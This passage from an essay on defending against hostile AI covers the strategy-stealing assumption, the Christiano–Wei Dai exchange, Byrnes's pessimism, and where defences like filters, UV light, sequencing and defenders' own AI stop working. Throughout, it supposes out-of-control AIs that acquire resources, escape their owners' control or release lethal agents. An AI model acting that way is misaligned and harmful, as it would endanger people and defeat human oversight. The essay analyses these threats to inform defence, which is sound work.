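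Having trustworthy AIs pursue whatever strategy a hostile AI would pursue is an attractive defence because nobody has to identify that strategy in advance. If the hostile AI would make money by inventing a new industry, the trustworthy AIs could invent one too. This defence even covers inventions nobody has thought of yet, provided the trustworthy AIs are capable enough to think of them.

Christiano proposed the strategy-stealing assumption for the sake of argument, and he discusses several ways it could fail. It depends on engineers knowing how to make AI trustworthy. People who care little about the distant future will have less influence over it than an AI that cares a lot, though he thinks this gives the AI only a one-time advantage. People might also hand their resources to an untrustworthy AI because doing so seemed sensible at the time. And some might never try to make their AI trustworthy,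 even if engineers knew how.

Wei Dai objects in the comments that people may be unable to copy a strategy they don't understand. A trustworthy AI that acts only as its owner would approve might have to give up a subtle plan that a hostile AI could carry out. Christiano answers that the owner could ask the AI to acquire resources and keep her in control of them, without approving each business decision. That would help with strong uncontainability, because she could benefit from methods she didn't understand, but she would have no easy way to tell whether she was still in control.

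Defenders can't usefully copy some strategies, even if they understand them perfectly. If a hostile AI released a deadly virus, people couldn't respond by doing the same without killing themselves. Copying works best when the two sides compete for something like money or territory, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and much less well when one side is willing to destroy what the other needs to live.

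Steven Byrnes is more pessimistic about defenders who have good AI. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), he argues that careful people might not trust their AI enough to let it act freely, and that strong defences could require measures that laws and public opinion don't allow. A hostile AI would have no such constraints. His argument applies even if the two AIs are equally capable.

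Making every AI obey its owner would not be enough either. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers a world in which engineers have achieved this but nobody limits who can own such an AI. The number of AIs able to improve themselves would keep growing, so defenders would have to be ready for each new owner, one of whom might want to cause a catastrophe.

### Where coverage stops

A threat-agnostic defence still depends on the threat having certain properties. Filters and masks work only against threats that arrive as particles in the air, and sequencing works only on threats with genes that ordinary laboratory equipment can read. A filter would catch mirror bacteria, for example, and ultraviolet light should damage their DNA as much as ordinary DNA, because unpolarised light affects both mirror forms equally. But the enzymes that laboratories normally use to read DNA evolved to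 work on the natural form, so standard sequencing would probably miss these bacteria.

An opponent that knows about a defence can avoid it. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* points out that people would have little reason to strike first to prevent a nanotechnology attack if they could build reliable defences just as easily. But it adds that its wider argument doesn't depend on nanotechnology, because a hostile AI could choose a weapon that was harder to stop.

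Defences that assume less about the attack tend to work against more kinds of attack. Gas masks bought in 1925 would have been almost useless against an atomic bomb, but a government that had spread its factories across many towns, for whatever reason, would have limited what each bomb could destroy. The table applies the same test to the other defences.

| Defence | Unknown instance | Unbuilt technology | Unconceived technology |
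|---|---|---|---|
| Air filters and masks | Stop most airborne particles, if people use them nearly everywhere | Catch mirror bacteria indoors, but not in soil or food | Help only if the threat arrives as particles in the air |
| Germicidal ultraviolet light | Inactivates many viruses, but spores resist it | Should kill mirror bacteria, but might not harm machines made of diamond | Helps only if the light damages the threat |
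| Sequencing of everything in a sample | Detects a new virus once enough people have it | Probably misses mirror bacteria, and machines have no genes | Helps only if the threat has readable genes |
| Refuges and stockpiles | Work while supplies last | May run out before self-replicators or mirror bacteria are gone | Help if walls keep the threat out and nobody attacks the refuge |
| Dispersed infrastructure and sandboxing | Limit what one flaw or failure can reach | Limit local damage, but not a self-replicator that spreads everywhere | Help if the damage is local |
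| Defenders' own AI | Finds and repairs flaws, if people install the repairs | Could design counters, if the defenders have time to build them | Could invent counters, if it is trustworthy, nearly as capable as the attacker and free to act |
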